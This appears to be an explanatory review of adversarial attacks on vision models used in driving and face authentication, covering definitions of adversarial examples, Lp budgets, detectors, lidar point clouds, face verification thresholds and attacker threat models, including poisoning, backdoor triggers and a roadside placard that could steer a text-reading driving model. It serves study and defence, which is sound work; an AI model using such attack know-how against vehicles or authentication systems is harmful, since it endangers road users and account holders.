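# Adversarial attacks on 2D and 3D vision models in driving and face authentication: definitions, threat models and evidence

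## How vehicles and face recognition systems turn sensor data into decisions

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to the model's input, or to the scene in front of its sensor, that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2013, first on programs that sort photographs into categories and later on the systems that steer cars and unlock phones. These later systems act on the output before a person checks it, so an error can cause a collision or let a stranger into someone's account. The attacks exploit the ordinary calculation that turns a sensor reading into a decision, which nearly always centres on a neural network.

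### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each of a fixed set of classes. For an image, the list holds the brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, with three values per pixel (red, green and blue) if the image is in colour. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, gives 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The final raw scores are called logits.

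The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. For class i with logit zᵢ, the softmax value is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these values as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest value. However, a network that outputs 0.99 is not guaranteed to be right 99 times in 100.

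A traffic-sign classifier with three classes (stop, speed limit and yield) might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a stop sign. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "stop". The loss measures how wrong this output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class. It is 0.17 here and would be 0 if that probability were 1.

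Training means finding weights that make the loss small over a large set of labelled examples. The training program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight increases slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. In *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) write the goal as minimising L(F(x), y) over the weights θ, where x is the input, F(x) the network's output and y the correct label.

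An attack uses the same loss as training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input, as described in lecture notes from MIT. The gradient then has one entry per pixel value, which gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing that value. An attacker who uses this gradient to increase the loss might shift the logits for the stop sign to 2.5, 3 and 1. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the label becomes "speed limit". Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute this gradient exactly, using the same software that trained the network.

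### Measuring the size of a change

Studies usually cap the size of the change an attacker can make to an image, because without a cap the attacker could change the label trivially by substituting a photograph of a different sign. The cap depends on how size is measured. The standard measures are the Lp norms, defined as (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) for a list of changes v.

An example grey image has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Change A adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.4 from the third. Change B adds 0.1 to all four.

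| Norm | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Change B is the larger of the two under L0 and the smaller under the other three. L0 and L-infinity are the count and the maximum given in the table, not the results of putting a number directly into the formula. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three colours differs.

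Limits under different norms are not interchangeable, and the difference between them grows with the size of the image. Adding 0.01 to each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph is a change of 0.01 under L-infinity but about 3.9 under L2. Few people would notice this change, yet under L2 it is almost four times as large as switching one value from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

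### From a camera image to the steering wheel

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2021) divides a car's driving software into three layers. The sensing layer collects data from cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and satellite positioning. The perception layer extracts objects and road features from that data, and the decision layer sets speed and steering.

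Most attacks target the object detection step of perception. A detector returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the original YOLO detector, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell proposes two boxes, making 98 candidates per image. For each box, the network outputs a position, a width and height, and a confidence that the box contains an object. For each cell, it also outputs a probability for each class. A box's final score is its confidence multiplied by the class probability.

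Many of these candidates cover the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The software also discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A detector can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot. It can miss an object whose score drops too low, report an object where there is none, or put the box in the wrong place. Some newer detectors, such as the transformer-based DETR, predict a fixed set of boxes and skip the suppression step, but they still output boxes and scores.

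Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they report a new object, and keep tracking a known object when the detector misses it for a few frames. The decision layer predicts where the tracked objects will go, plans a path around them, and passes that path to a controller, which sets the steering, throttle and brakes.

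Detection, planning and control run at different speeds. Gammelli and colleagues give typical figures for a small drone of about 30 detections, 10 new plans and 200 control updates a second. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera records 30 frames a second moves just under half a metre between frames. An error in one frame may therefore never affect braking, and an attacker usually has to fool the detector repeatedly as the distance and viewing angle change.

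Planning software normally has no access to the raw images. Kim and Kaur (2024) point out in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that perception is therefore directly exposed to attack, while planning is affected indirectly, through perception errors. End-to-end systems are an exception. In DAVE-2, an early example cited by Deng and colleagues, a single network converts the front camera image into a steering angle without producing a list of bounding boxes in between. Gammelli and colleagues describe a recent shift towards such designs, which blur the line between perception and planning.

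### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

A lidar measures distance by sending out a short infrared pulse in a known direction and timing the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. The distance and the direction of the beam give one point with coordinates x, y and z, and the sensor usually records the strength of the echo as well. Repeating this in many directions, up to millions of times a second, produces a point cloud.

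If no echo comes back, the sensor records no point. A surface that absorbs the light or lets it through therefore gives the software much the same data as empty space.

A point cloud differs from an image in two ways that affect network design. First, its points have no inherent order. In an image, a value's place in the list determines which pixel it belongs to, but each point in a cloud includes its own coordinates, so shuffling the list doesn't change the scene. A network should therefore give the same label to all 1,000! orderings of a thousand points. Second, the points are unevenly distributed. The beams spread out as they travel, so roughly one-sixteenth as many hit a car at 40 metres as hit the same car at 10 metres, and none hit the car's far side.

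*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) solves the ordering problem by taking a maximum. It applies the same small network to each point separately to compute 1,024 features, then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. For example, three points with two features each, (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), give (0.7, 0.9) in any order. A few further layers turn this summary into class scores. On a standard test of shape recognition, accuracy was 87.1% with the maximum, 83.8% with an average over the points, and 24.2% with a plain network that read the points as a list.

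In the small example, deleting the third point would not change the output, because it supplies none of the maxima. Qi and colleagues call the points that do supply a maximum the critical points, and found that they roughly trace the skeleton of the object. They proved that the output stays the same as long as all the critical points remain and no added point exceeds an existing maximum. This helps to explain why PointNet copes well with missing data. When they dropped half of the points at random, its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, whereas the accuracy of VoxNet, a network that works on a coarse 3D grid, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. But random loss is a mild test because it tends to leave a neighbour close to each lost critical point, while an attacker who knows the network can target the critical points and their neighbours together.

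PointNet's design does not guarantee that rotating a point cloud leaves its label unchanged, although Kim and Kaur describe its labels as unaffected by rotation. A small sub-network is meant to turn each cloud to a standard position, and Qi and colleagues trained PointNet on shapes rotated about the vertical axis. Both measures help with rotation, but neither provides a proof like the one showing that the order of the points does not affect the label.

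The usual test for such classifiers is ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each object and scaled the result to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. Using a fixed number of points makes it easy to process many shapes at once, and they found that accuracy levelled off at around a thousand points. Much later work also uses 1,024 points. These point clouds cover every side of an object at even density and contain no background. They are therefore far cleaner than the clouds a car's lidar records, and results on ModelNet40 may not carry over to the road.

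A full lidar scan is too large for most networks of this kind, and the car needs boxes rather than one label, so lidar detectors first sort the points into a regular grid. VoxelNet divides space into small boxes called voxels, summarises the points in each voxel (again with a maximum) and runs a 3D version of an image network over the grid. Gammelli and colleagues calculate that an area 100 by 100 metres and 10 metres high, divided into voxels 10 centimetres wide, contains 100 million cells, nearly all of them empty. Software can save work by skipping the empty cells. PointPillars replaces the stacks of voxels with vertical columns, which produces a flat map of the scene from above, known as a bird's-eye view. At the same resolution, this map has one million cells and an ordinary image network can process it quickly, but some detail about height is lost. Both methods output 3D boxes with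 classes and confidence scores.

### Face verification

The maker of a phone that checks its owner's face cannot train a class for every future customer. The system instead uses a network that turns any face image into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart. When the owner enrols, the phone stores an embedding. At each later attempt, it computes a new one and compares the two.

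A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The system accepts a face if its score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, it would accept a new photograph of the owner that scores 0.65 and reject a photograph of a stranger that scores 0.05.

The threshold sets the balance between two errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, while identification searches a whole gallery, which gives more chances for a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000,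 a search through 10,000 strangers produces one false match on average. These rates describe people who don't try to deceive the system. The similarity score has a gradient with respect to the image, as a classifier's loss does, so an attacker can try to push the score across the threshold in either direction.

The comparison alone cannot distinguish a face from a good photograph of it. Many systems add a liveness check, which looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, such as movement on request, skin texture or depth. Some phones measure depth with structured light. A projector casts a known pattern, often of infrared dots, and a camera a short distance to one side records where the dots land. Nearer surfaces shift the dots further, and the software calculates the distance by triangulation. A printed photograph appears flat in the resulting depth map. The system can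 use the depth map only for the liveness check, or also to match the shape of the face.

### Sorting attacks into 2D and 3D

Li and colleagues classify an attack as 2D or 3D by the data that the model receives. The shape of the attacker's object is a poor guide, because cameras, lidars and depth sensors all observe a three-dimensional world. Li and colleagues give the example of a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel it. This is a 2D attack because the classifier receives a flat photograph of the turtle. An attack on a lidar detector is 3D because the detector's input is a point cloud, even if it later flattens the points into a bird's-eye view. By the same rule, an attack on a camera system that estimates 3D boxes from photographs is 2D.

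## What counts as an adversarial example

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". It showed that altering an image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference could change a network's answer. When the researchers altered a random selection of photographs, the network labelled every one "ostrich". The pattern of the change mattered more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small network misclassify every digit in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

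Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated the same weakness as a security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper they posted online in 2017. They asked how an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector trained on examples. The two groups defined the attacker's task differently, and most later work uses one of their definitions.

### The smallest change and the fixed budget

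Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x. Szegedy and colleagues choose a wrong label l and look for the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps them all in the valid range. The solution is the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. Li and colleagues give a more general version that allows any Lp norm and any label other than f(x).

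Biggio and colleagues start from a detector with two classes, malicious and legitimate. It computes a score g(x) and calls a file malicious if the score is positive. Given a malicious file x⁰, the attacker

minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The distance d stands for the attacker's effort or cost and has nothing to do with visibility. For spam it might be the number of words the sender changes. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues counted the keywords that the attacker added, and 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a simple linear detector. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe an extension to many classes, in which the attacker maximises the classifier's confidence in a wrong one. For images, researchers usually write the budget version with the training loss:

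maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L, F and y mean the same as in training and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Any δ within the budget that makes the label wrong gives an adversarial example.

The two definitions can rank models differently. Suppose three test images need changes of at least 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 to fool model A, and 0.06 each to fool model B. Model A looks stronger by average distance, 0.18 against 0.06. But an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can fool A on two images and B on none, while one with a budget of 0.10 can fool A on two and B on all three. Someone who knew the exact smallest distances could calculate the result for any budget, but the result for one budget doesn't determine the results for others.

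The smallest successful change produces an image that only just crosses the boundary between two labels, so a slight adjustment to the detector's threshold can make the attack fail. Biggio and colleagues give this as their reason for pushing the detector's score as low as the budget allows.

### What the definitions assume about the true label

Both definitions assume that the permitted changes leave the correct answer the same. Szegedy and colleagues say explicitly that a small change cannot alter the category of the object. But their formula sets no upper limit on the size of the change, so for a very robust classifier, the closest image to the original that it labels "ostrich" might be a picture of an ostrich.

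Biggio and colleagues require the altered file to remain malicious, and they enforce this with rules specific to the file type. Their attacker can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them, because removal could corrupt the file. Limiting only the size of the change gives weaker assurance that the original label still applies, as their test on digits shows. They altered a "3", keeping the total change within about 19.6 under the L1 norm, until a classifier labelled it a "7". When they added a term that favoured images resembling real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and it is debatable whether "3" is still the right label for it.

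*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the assumption explicit by introducing an oracle O(x), in practice a group of people, which gives the true label of any input, or a "garbage" label if the input has none. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example for a classifier f is any input x* that an attacker creates such that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). The budget definition starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and replaces this condition with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The replacement is safe only if O(x*) = O(x) for every x* within the budget, but it lets a program check the condition without anyone looking at the image.

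The narrow usage soon became common. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as images made by applying small, deliberately worst-case changes to images from a dataset.

### Five kinds of attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) return to the broad definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. They then sort attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, and look for a realistic example of each kind.

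| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that no person can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | any input that looks real to a person | a banned visitor in disguise, passing cameras and guards |
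| Content-constrained input | any input that carries the required content | spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | a thief unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

These cases differ in whether the attacker has to start from a particular input and in what people nearby will tolerate. Someone pirating a boxing match must show that match, but a spammer can write a new message from scratch. The pirate's viewers want him to succeed and don't mind a cropped picture, while guards at an entrance are looking for anything odd.

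Li and colleagues credit Gilmer and colleagues with only three classes: imperceptible, content-preserving and unconstrained perturbations. This shorter list works for most algorithms that edit digital images, but it omits non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. It also calls some attacks perturbations even though they have no original to perturb. The omission matters for face recognition because a visitor in disguise has more freedom than someone editing a given photograph, but less than a thief trying to unlock a phone in private. Li and colleagues also associate the imperceptible class with Lp norms, which Gilmer and colleagues consider a poor measure of what people notice.

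### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Under the broad definition, an ordinary photograph that a classifier mislabels is an adversarial example only if an attacker chose it. For instance, an attacker might search a collection of photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong, and then submit it. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every model that makes errors on its test set is vulnerable to it, and a defence that increases those errors makes the attack easier. The budget definition excludes such photographs, because it requires the attacker to start from an image that the classifier labels correctly.

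A rotated photograph that fools a classifier is an adversarial example in the broad sense if an attacker picked the angle, but it will usually exceed a small Lp budget. A photograph rotated by a few degrees still shows the same scene, but the change can be huge under every Lp norm because many pixels now show a different part of the scene. Shifting an image can have the same effect. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the largest possible change under L-infinity. Rotation can also change the right answer, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

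Visible stickers on a stop sign exceed a limit meant to keep changes invisible, although they may satisfy an L0 limit, which restricts only the number of altered pixels. A driver can still read the sign, so the true label is "stop" and any other output is wrong. But if the attacker puts a bag over the sign, a driver can't see a stop sign either. The output "no stop sign" then describes the image accurately, but the car may still drive through the junction, so the attacker can succeed without causing a labelling error. Gilmer and colleagues take this as a sign that research on adversarial examples may miss something important about a system's security.

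Disguises raise a different problem because they can fool people too. Suppose that Adam wears a lifelike mask of Ben, and both a guard and a face recognition system take him for Ben. The system agrees with the guard but is wrong about who is there. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, argue that a mistake should not be defined as a departure from human judgement. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people think. There is also a right answer about who is behind the mask, so the mask counts as an adversarial example even though it fools the guard.

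A driving model that can read text might follow a roadside placard that says to turn left. The model may have located the placard and read every word correctly, so there is no error under a definition that only compares labels. The placard is an adversarial example only if "wrong output" includes a wrong action. This broader definition is more useful for vehicles, because wrong steering or braking can hurt someone.

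### When the right answer changes and the output does not

An attacker can also change the true label while the model's output stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance adversarial example. It must meet three conditions:

- f(x*) = f(x), so the output is unchanged;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not the garbage label, so the input now belongs to a different class;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

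In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models that are too insensitive to changes still classify it as a 3. The altered image is an adversarial example in the broad sense because the classification is wrong. Neither standard definition covers it, since both require the output to change.

To produce such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit and searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 55% of images under L0. Under L-infinity, it succeeded on 21% with a budget of 0.3 and 37% with 0.4. The hand-edited images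 succeeded 88% of the time with a budget of 0.4, which is generous because it lets the attacker dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4.

One of the tested models came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could stop it from giving the original label. On the 100 automatically generated examples with changes up to that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with the human labels on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model's label stays the same even when the change to the image makes a different label correct.

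Every robust model in the study did worse on these images than the undefended network, under both norms. Among the successful automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none, though these percentages come from only about 20 images. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

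A budget, meaning a limit on the size of a change, can fail because the distance between two images under a norm doesn't always match how different they look to people. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance 0.3 from x, and another image, at distance 0.5, still shows the same thing as x. No single budget guarantees the correct label for both images. A model trained with a budget below 0.3 may mislabel the image at 0.5, and a model that keeps x's label for every change up to 0.5 must mislabel the image at 0.3.

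Tramèr and colleagues prove that solving this problem by constructing a perfect measure of distance is as hard as classifying images perfectly. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could label any new image correctly by comparing it with one known example per class.

These experiments used only handwritten digits, because in 2020 models could not resist such large changes on any other vision task. The mismatch also exists in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original, and showed that random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. They did not measure how often models fail on photographs altered like this.

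### Are people swayed by the same changes?

People's judgments can define the correct label only if the attacker's changes don't mislead people too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 participants. They designed each change to fool ten networks, which makes it more likely to fool other observers. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, because the human eye sees fine detail only in the middle of its view. The changes were as large as 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so they were visible on the screen.

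Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, by pressing a button. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns. One set of photographs was unaltered. A second set had a change that pushed each photograph towards the other class. A third set had the same kind of change, but with the change flipped upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but rarely fools a network. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the second set than on each of the other two.

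| Image group | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The comparison with the flipped change is more informative, and 22 of 35 is fairly close to an even split. Averaged over all trials, however, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

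Elsayed and colleagues got clearer evidence from another test, in which participants had to choose between two classes when the image showed neither. For example, they had to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog. In all three image groups, participants picked the class the attacker had targeted significantly more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain a preference for one particular wrong answer. The effect was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

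With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object, which is why Elsayed and colleagues say that the true class had not changed. Whether a change preserves content can therefore depend on how long someone looks. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later reported that much smaller changes also bias people's choices, even when people look for longer. But a bias in a forced choice is a weak effect, because someone who finds one of two pictures slightly more cat-like may still easily see that both show a vase.

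### Does an attack need to be invisible?

Much of the research on defences assumes that an attacker must keep the change too small to notice. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this is the wrong requirement for security. Their argument has four premises:

1. A security test should cover what real attackers can do and would want to do.
2. Attackers prefer the easiest method that works, and they hide a change only if discovery would cost them something.
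3. Attacks on real systems do not require changes that nobody can detect.
4. A model that resists undetectable changes may still fail under visible ones.

It follows that resistance to undetectable changes is poor evidence that a system is secure.

Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as their main illustration of how attackers choose a method. An attacker can knock a sign down without the effort and expertise needed to alter it subtly. Removing the sign also works in any light and from any angle, while an altered sign may not work on the car's actual model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even without an attack. They make a similar point about a guarded entrance, where an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

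The third premise is the least secure because it rests on a search for examples. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and by 2018 they had not found a compelling one. They also accept that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer and be easier to deny. A fallen stop sign is obvious and someone will probably report it, whereas a sign that only machines misread could stay up for weeks. This gives attackers a reason to prefer subtle changes, but not to insist on undetectable ones.

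Models can resist small changes to an image and still fail under visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, which resisted L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving every digit readable to a person, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. Finding one took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model's design or training data.

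Testing with small budgets is still useful because a change too small for anyone to notice should not alter the right answer, or a reliable model's output. A model that fails this test has a fault, though passing does not show that it is secure. The test is also easy to run on thousands of images, because each altered image keeps the label of its original. Labels cannot be reused so easily after visible changes because, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content.

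Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with parts of the paper and gives his own view in it. He defends work on small changes as basic research that may later help security. He also argues that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He thinks the choice between models should depend on how often attackers are likely to be present. One defended model makes more errors on ordinary images than an undefended one, so using it would be justified only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

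According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the small-budget problem in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solving it would help with harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly against the chosen norm, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. Small budgets are therefore justified as a minimum test, if they are small enough not to change the true label, but are less convincing as the main goal of training. Tramèr and colleagues found that training digit classifiers with L-infinity budgets even below 0.1 made them more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended models. A carmaker whose model passes the test would still need to work out what an attacker on the road can change.

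## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a system is secure, because a car that copes with stickers on a sign may still fail if someone tampers with its software. In the budget formula for adversarial examples, the loss represents what the attacker wants, and the budget limits what the attacker can do. The formula leaves out the attacker's knowledge, which determines how well the attacker can solve it. An attacker without the model's weights must estimate the gradient, use one from another model or guess.

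### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an unauthorised person could interfere with it. Li and colleagues divide it into the training data, the trained model and the test data (the inputs the model receives in use). Gupta and Passerone (2026) reach almost the same division in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They started with sixteen known points of attack on a generic biometric system, such as a fake face at the sensor or an altered match score, and looked for the corresponding parts of a car's vision system.

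Attackers give adversarial examples to a model as inputs after training has finished. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several other attacks on machine learning enter at a different point or have a different purpose.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model makes errors. Li and colleagues describe this as changing labels, but Vassilev and colleagues also include clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels. A backdoor attack uses altered training data to make the model respond to a trigger, such as a particular sticker. The model gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains the trigger, and works normally otherwise.

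Model extraction means copying a model, for example by sending it many inputs and training a second model on its outputs. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular record, such as one person's photograph, was in the training data. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes a few bits of the stored weights, which makes the model misclassify unaltered inputs.

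An adversarial pattern on a stop sign exploits a model trained on clean data. A backdoor trigger can look just like that pattern, but it works only because the attacker tampered with the training first. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

Gupta and Passerone list eight attacks on a car's vision system. Poisoning and data theft target the data. Extraction, membership inference, corruption of the model's logic and side-channel attacks target the model. A side-channel attack infers secrets from physical traces such as power use or timing. Evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks target the inputs. A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts data between the sensor and the model and can alter it.

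The distinction between these last two matters when reading studies of small image changes, because many of these studies edit pixel values directly. Any user can do this on a website that accepts uploaded photographs, but on a car the attacker needs access to the data path between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access could substitute a different image instead.

### What the attacker wants

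Security engineers traditionally sort an attacker's goals by the property the attack violates. An attack on confidentiality reveals secret information, such as training data or weights. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong outputs, and an attack on availability stops legitimate users from relying on it. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", but they apply the term to both the training data and the model.

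Adversarial examples mainly attack integrity, but they can also affect availability and confidentiality. Gupta and Passerone record a direct effect on integrity and an indirect one on availability. Repeated errors can put a vehicle out of service, as when a robotaxi detects a false obstacle every time it tries to move off. Vassilev and colleagues also describe energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a model's service while it is in use and require only black-box access. In face authentication, a single wrong acceptance can breach confidentiality by exposing everything in the account.

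An untargeted attacker wants any label other than the correct label y, so it maximises L(F(x + δ), y). A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so it minimises L(F(x + δ), t). Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so under the same budget the best possible untargeted attack succeeds at least as often. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that targeted attacks generally succeed less often. The two goals are identical when there are only two classes.

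The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks also affects how much harm a success represents. An untargeted success rate counts a stop sign classified as a yield sign the same as one classified as a speed-limit sign. A car will probably still slow down for a yield sign, but the speed-limit error could be far more dangerous.

For a detector, the attacker usually wants to hide a real object, create a false one, or alter the class or position of a real one. Gupta and Passerone cite an example of each: a printed patch that stopped a detector from finding the car it was on, posters on the road surface that made detectors report objects that weren't there, and stop signs that a detector labelled as something else. To hide an object, the attacker must lower the score of every candidate box that covers it, because a single box above the threshold is enough for a detection. Creating an object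 therefore takes only one such box, although a tracker usually requires it to appear in several frames.

In face recognition, the corresponding goals are dodging and impersonation. If s is the similarity score and τ the threshold, then

- dodging requires s(attacker's image, attacker's own record) < τ;
- impersonation requires s(attacker's image, victim's record) ≥ τ.

Someone on a watch list wants to dodge recognition, while a phone thief wants to impersonate the owner. A banned visitor posing as an employee must do both if the entrance also checks faces against a list of banned people.

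### What the attacker knows

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows, but researchers define them differently. Li and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also require knowledge of the training data. Someone who has downloaded an open model without its training data can still compute the exact gradient, but is a white-box attacker under the first definition and a grey-box attacker under the second.

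Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A defence that survives such a test doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. If somebody leaks the model, a defence that survives only black-box attacks may fail.

Black-box attackers also differ in what they learn from each attempt. If a change lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.84 to 0.70, an attacker who sees the scores knows that it helped, while one who sees only the top label gets "stop" both times and learns much less. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool a classifier with typically under 1,000 queries.

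An attacker may easily send a thousand queries to an online service that answers automatically, but a thief cannot do the same with a phone that asks for a passcode after five failed attempts. A bystander who attacks a passing car sees only the car's behaviour, not a label or score, and that behaviour also depends on traffic and the planning software. An attacker who owns the same model of car can repeat the test in private, although each trial takes much longer than an online query.

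Cloud services may be harder to attack than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes reports of success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but found black-box attacks less effective against real cloud services. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks' effectiveness.

### What the attacker can do

Li and colleagues arrange attackers on a single scale from weak to strong:

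1. can change test data and obtain only the top label;
2. can obtain confidence scores;
3. can read the weights and training data;
4. can change the training data;
5. can change the weights.

They say that an attacker's knowledge usually depends on these abilities. This is often true of insiders, since an employee who can replace a model's weights can probably read them too. The scale combines knowledge and ability, since its second and third steps concern what the attacker can find out and its fourth and fifth concern what the attacker can change.

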